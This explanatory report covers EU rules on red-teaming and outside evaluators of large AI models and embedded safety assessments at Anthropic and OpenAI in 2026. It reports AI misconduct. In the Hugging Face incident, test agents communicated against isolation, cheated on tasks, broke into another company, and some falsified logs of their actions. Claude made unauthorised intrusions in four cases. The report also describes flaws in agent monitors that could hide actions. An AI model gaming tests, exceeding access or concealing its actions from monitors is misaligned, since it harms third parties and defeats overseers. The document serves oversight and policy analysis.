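The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes the Code's first draft, in which signatories promised "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties. The final text still requires outside evaluators but adds two exceptions.

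The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on light benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. This makes sense for a smaller version of a model that has already been through the whole process. But a model can also serve as a reference if it was on the market before the Code came out and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, even if nobody tested it to the Code's standard. The leading models of late 2026 are far ahead of anything from mid-2025, so this loophole mostly helps weaker models.

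The second exception applies when a developer searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. A developer that relies on this exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and must justify itself in the Model Report. A company that offered unattractive terms might get no applicants, and the AI Office would have to judge from the file whether the search had been genuine.

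Evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The Code does not specify whether a small testing firm that earns most of its income from one developer would meet this requirement. It also leaves "adequately qualified" fairly open, and the European Commission invited experts to a workshop to help the AI Office develop requirements.

### What the Code settles that NIST left open

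The table compares the Code with NIST's most detailed guidance on red-teaming, its second draft on misuse, across the eight items that a testing standard must specify.

| Item | NIST's second draft | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Harms to look for | Deliberate misuse; developer picks the threats | Weapons, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation, plus others the developer identifies |
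| Testers' skill | Developer compares testers with attackers | Examples: a relevant PhD, a published test method or three years' experience |
| Access | Developer decides | "Adequate", including, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Elicitation effort | Aim for maximum performance | State of the art, and at least a match for likely attackers |
| Time | Developer decides | At least 20 business days suits most tests |
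| Counting a success | Developer sets a goal and a measure | Developer decides, but must report how it scored the tests |
| Independence | One factor in choosing testers | Outside evaluators required, with two exceptions |
| Content of the report | High-level summary of results | All relevant results, methods, samples and reasons |

The biggest advance is on testers' time, access and independence, because an inspector can check these from contracts and logs. A developer that gave its testers three days would have to explain why they didn't need four weeks, the Code's benchmark for most tests.

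Several other items depend on words such as "appropriate" and "state of the art". The Code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, and best practice as what developers of these models accept as best. The standard therefore rises as the leading companies improve their testing, which gives them some influence over how fast it rises. The Code lists red-teaming as only one possible evaluation method, but it separately requires developers to test their safeguards under attack, for example with jailbreaks. It sets no minimum number of attempts, so a company can report a reassuring attack success rate from a small test if it describes the test.

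### What the public may read

Signatories must publish a summary of each Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary gives high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards, and the developer may remove anything that would weaken its defences or reveal sensitive commercial information. Models that qualify as similarly safe need no summary. Unlike California's law, the Code does not require the developer to describe or justify what it removed.

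The Code helps the public more by protecting outside testers. After release, signatories must give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the exception for similarly safe models applies. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. Researchers had asked American companies for such a safe harbour in 2024. Developers still choose the evaluators but must publish their selection criteria.

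Employees and contractors of AI developers can report violations to the AI Office anonymously, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Contractors presumably include hired red-teamers, whom California's law appears not to protect. The AI Office's general complaints tool excludes the duties on general-purpose models. Companies that build products on such a model can complain about its developer, but a patient or journalist who suspected that a developer had skipped its red-teaming could use neither the complaints tool nor the route open to those companies.

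### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers red-teaming. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

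Meta still has to comply with Article 55 for any of its models that the article covers in the EU. But it has not promised to send a Model Report at release, so the AI Office may have to request documents that Google and OpenAI send unprompted.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can request documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The rules for the office's evaluations took effect on 10 August. They require the Commission to specify how a developer must give it access and cover the appointment of independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. For models already on sale before August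 2025, the Commission cannot enforce the duties until August 2027, according to Hill (2025) in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and went to some of the most advanced developers, which the Commission did not name.

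Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that in the second set, the Commission asked companies what access they gave outside evaluators and what they did about the evaluators' safety recommendations. System cards seldom cover companies' responses to such recommendations. OpenAI made an exception for gpt-oss, explaining which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

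The requests followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests, including a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Under the Code, a developer whose model causes a serious cybersecurity breach must send the AI Office an initial report within five days, even if no one is injured. That looks stricter than the state laws, under which the Hugging Face break-in was arguably not reportable. But the AI Act's definition of a serious incident overrides the Code's wording, and it refers to harm to people, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. OpenAI could argue that the theft of test answers did not amount to such harm.

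On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission is also building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

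By early December, the Commission did not appear to have announced a fine, a recall or a completed evaluation under these powers. It also does not appear to have released any Model Report or set up a public register of the summaries. An outsider who finds no summary for a model cannot tell whether the developer broke its promise, claimed the exception for similarly safe models or decided that publication was unnecessary.

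### Too much work, or too little to read

Kaplan's objection that the Code goes beyond the Act has some basis, since Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, 20 business days or six-monthly updates. But a company can decline to sign, as Meta did, and propose another way to comply. The leading developers already do much of what the Code requires. Anthropic, for example, published a 319-page card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The burden is harder to justify for companies that cross 10^25 operations without being near the frontier. The Code lets small and medium-sized firms give less detail, but it could not change the threshold, which the Act sets.

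In the Omnibus, EU legislators accepted that preparing for the high-risk rules had cost companies more than expected and postponed those rules, but they did not postpone the rules on systemic risk. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He said an order to stop using a system until its maker proves compliance could hurt a company more than a fine.

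Critics of confidentiality object that the public has to take the Commission's word. But confidentiality has a benefit, because developers will put more in a file that their rivals, and people suing them, cannot easily obtain. The European arrangement comes closest so far to the tiered disclosure that Kolt and colleagues proposed, though it leaves developers almost entirely in control of the public tier. If a public summary were misleading, officials could detect this by comparing it with the full report, but readers could not.

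The arrangement therefore depends on whether the AI Office can read and challenge the reports it receives. If 15 developers each released three covered models a year, with reports as long as Anthropic's card, the office would receive more than 14,000 pages a year before any updates. The experts who led the drafting asked the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and to recruit as the British institute does, with higher pay and faster hiring. The Omnibus directs the Commission to give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but its recital on the subject sets no number.

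## Outside assessors working inside the companies

The Model Reports that the EU's AI Office receives contain the developer's own account and a few sample answers. Since March 2026, a small number of outsiders have been able to check such claims inside the leading American companies, using the companies' own computers and questioning their staff. How much of what they find becomes public depends on their contracts, which differ between companies and sometimes between visits.

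### From hired testers to people with desks

In the most common arrangement, a company gives outside testers access to a version of a model and receives their findings. Access is usually through an API, which lets the testers' programs send requests to the model. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, testers need the company's approval to publish. Testers with this kind of access can learn what a model will do for them, but very little about how the company uses it internally, such as whether anyone monitors the AI agents that write its code.

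An assessor can also review the company's own reasoning. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). The version it read included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one. Such a reviewer can tell readers whether the removed passages support the report's conclusion, but still relies on the company's description of its own systems.

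An embedded assessment reduces that reliance. Charnock and colleagues use the term for work in which assessors get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents similar to that of employees in comparable roles. METR carried out the first one in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks red-teaming part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The exercise exposed several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. For example, the system monitored only activity that it attributed to one Anthropic product, so it would have missed an agent whose activity carried another label. This fault was in the software around the model, so nobody could have found it by questioning the model through an API.

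Other industries have had resident inspectors for decades. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at each power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate without a federal inspector present. Anthropic compares its own arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. An important difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their assessors, while banks cannot choose their examiners. Experts told Reuters that this raises doubts about the assessors' independence.

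### From silence to a full report

Charnock and colleagues describe four degrees of public disclosure for an embedded assessment. At the first, nobody outside learns that it took place, which is also the default for the US government's secret tests of 2026. At the second, the assessor names the company, the purpose and the dates but gives no findings, so readers may take the review itself as evidence that the company's practices are sound. The third is a summary report, which adds the main findings and recommendations, the access the assessors had and the limits of the work. The fourth is a detailed report, which also gives the methods and evidence so that readers can tell a well-supported conclusion from a tentative one.

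Publishing more detail takes more work, prolongs arguments about redactions and is more likely to expose a weakness, so companies may refuse to take part. An exit clause could reassure them by letting them block publication of the findings, as long as the public learns that the assessment happened. Companies would be most tempted to use the clause when the findings were bad, so a sensible reader would treat a notice that gives only the dates and purpose as a warning, unless the company could show that it was protecting a real secret.

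Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. They also want the developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt, how, and why it has rejected any important ones. OpenAI did this once, for gpt-oss, and the proposal would extend the practice to every assessment.

### What METR may publish about Anthropic

In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A later Reuters story, carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, quoted no named source but cited a person familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic announced the outcome of the talks on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

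Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of the company's own risk-assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built.

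Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories the two sides defined beforehand. METR may publicly say it thinks a redaction was unjustified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

METR is the only assessor with these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of assessors. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Assessors in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions, which they may dispute publicly. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and has held early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into.

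The scheme is likely to be weakest on commercial secrets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting developers remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. But some facts, such as how much AI speeds up the company's research, are both commercially sensitive and central to an assessment.

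### The review of October 2026

Five days after the announcement, METR published a review that it had written under older and much more restrictive terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and did not have employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after the company commented but kept all its conclusions.

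The section under review in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concerns misalignment, and Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from it was low as of July 2026. Its argument has eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if a model misbehaved. Anthropic also published Claude's review of the assessment, but this is no substitute for an outsider's review.

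METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but for a different reason. Jurkovic and colleagues were reassured mainly by the models' limited capabilities, and much less by the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

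The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After reading them, METR thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much without knowing it. METR could correct this impression without publishing the examples, which is the main practical argument for letting an assessor read what the public can't.

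The review is also reasonable evidence that Anthropic will tolerate criticism it could suppress. It is weaker evidence of how often the company tolerates such criticism, because a vetoed review might never have become public.

METR had reached a similar split verdict in May, when it reviewed an earlier risk report (METR, 2026). It agreed that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests of the model. Since Anthropic planned to correct its report, METR published two reviews, one of the original text and one of the expected revision.

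### Conclusions without the evidence

Much of the evidence behind METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, is secret. METR had a private version of the risk report and extensive other internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

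ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that a companion analysis found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in response, "We redacted a lot". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

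That is a good reason to withhold the causes, and the public still learned the rate. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers of such a review have to trust METR's judgement, since they cannot repeat its reasoning. The finding also makes October's reassurance look short-lived. If risk is low mainly because the models are not yet capable enough, faster development means it will stay low for less time.

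### A test that broke into another company

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI then invited two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August.

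About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. METR concluded that they attacked more to learn how the test was scored than to steal the answers. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but joined anyway. Agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and did so on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

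OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover. The scope left out earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans for preventing a repeat. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. METR listed the gaps in its data in successive drafts, and in response OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied more data, so the work took six days in all.

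Even so, the investigators could not question the model involved, according to Charnock and colleagues. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading, by necessity, to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations into the causes of such incidents to include running every model involved to reproduce its behaviour, reviewing complete transcripts, interviewing staff, and searching the training data for similar episodes.

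OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public report, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated on the first page that the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise.

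METR also admitted in writing, as assessors rarely do, that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. This affected its judgement while drafting the report and negotiating redactions. METR stands by its findings, but any assessor that needs a company's invitation has a reason to soften its criticism.

The public still got a far fuller account than the state laws appear to have required.

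Anthropic has had accidents of the same kind. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some of the relevant records, and the company discovered the fourth case in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

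### OpenAI's assessors

While one team was investigating the break-in, OpenAI ran a separate trial of embedded assessment from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices and had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several flaws in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI says it has since repaired the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but neither group has verified the repairs.

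OpenAI received a 61-page report, and under the agreement the public got a broad summary on 22 October. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the assessors could not independently disclose that it had done so. After the Hugging Face investigation, assessors could say, at least in general terms, that material had been redacted, so OpenAI had agreed to two different standards in the same summer. METR and Redwood expect more transparency in future.

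In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors in a statement titled *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research and METR had tested its models before. The others are the research lab Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

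| Arrangement | What the assessors can examine | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teamers on OpenAI's 2025 terms | A model, often before release | OpenAI, which must approve |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic, which must approve |
| METR at Anthropic since October 2026 | Nearly everything an internal risk team sees | METR, subject to narrow redactions it may dispute in public |
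| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face break-in | Messages and transcripts from the incident | OpenAI could redact anything non-public; METR could say whether that mattered |
| METR and Redwood in OpenAI's summer trial | Internal code, documents and some staff | Summary only; OpenAI could redact without notice |
| OpenAI's four assessors since November 2026 | An agreed subject | The assessors, subject to redaction of confidential information and requests to delay |

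The strength of OpenAI's new terms depends on what "confidential" means. In the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, the term covered the assessor's own work product. A right to redact everything confidential in that sense would be close to a veto, whereas Anthropic has committed to narrow categories of redaction. The agreed scope also matters more than it seems, because Charnock and colleagues value embedded work largely for the chance to follow up unexpected findings.

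### Three dismissals

Assessors learn a good deal by talking to staff and comparing what they say with the official account, because staff know which written procedures people ignore. On 9 October, between the summer trial and the new agreements, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI called the three researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company objected to the manner of communication with METR, and Korbak replied that talking to METR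 was the job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Both sides could be right about the facts they emphasise. An employee whose job includes talking to an assessor can still send something the rules forbid, and a company can frighten everyone else by enforcing a genuine rule. To judge between them, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had agreed to let METR receive.

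Whoever is right, other employees who can't tell what they may share will probably say less, and the assessor will not know what is missing. California's whistleblower protection does not cover reports to a private assessor, but a contract could protect them. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Anthropic's rule about treating METR's team as colleagues at least makes clear what its employees may share.

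David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the same week as the dismissals. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes his argument that companies are not careful enough and that reform must reach their culture as well as their rules. An assessor working inside a company can read all its rules, but learns about its culture mostly from people who feel free to talk.

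### The White House accord

By then the leading companies had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, on 29 September 2026. According to Anthropic's summary, the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord also gives committees of the companies' boards a role in oversight.

Unlike METR, a board committee can order management to stop. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to take serious unresolved concerns to such a body, for example OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and to a government agency if that fails. But committee members are responsible for the company's interests as well as its safety, and they have little reason to publish bad news voluntarily.

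The accord does not explicitly require publication, so a signatory could hire an auditor, show an alarming report to its board and tell the public nothing. Signatories can also choose between "auditors" and "evaluators", who may do different work. An auditor may only check whether a company followed its own procedures, as Illinois will require from 2028, while an evaluator may attack the monitoring system to see whether it works. METR is free to publish its findings at Anthropic because of its agreement with the company, and the accord does not require any other developer to offer the same.

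### Testers whom nobody invited

Most people who find flaws in AI models have no agreement with the developer. They use the public product, and trying to break it may violate its terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to take legal action against people who do this research in good faith, or suspend their accounts for it.

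The protection for testers' accounts may matter more in practice. Measuring a low attack success rate takes many attempts, and repeated attempts to break the safeguards can lead a developer to close an account. A tester cut off early would learn almost nothing, and the developer could truthfully say that nobody had reported a problem.

In computer security, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, already recommends a version of the legal promise, in which organisations treat good-faith research under their disclosure policies as authorised and commit not to sue. An invited assessor can put the same promise in a contract, which also sets out the permitted methods. For uninvited testers, a published policy has to cover both, and it is harder to write because a request for help with a nerve agent looks the same from a researcher and from a terrorist. A developer will therefore want to know who is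 asking, or to require testers to report to it before they publish. If it could then delay publication indefinitely, the safe harbour would give it the veto that METR has just escaped at Anthropic. The EU's Code of Practice avoids this by normally limiting the delay to 30 business days, but only for evaluators whom the developer has accepted.

A developer's promise not to sue a tester also cannot cover harm to others. If an independent tester's agent left its test and got into another company's computers, as an OpenAI agent did, the developer could choose not to sue the tester, but the other company could still do so.
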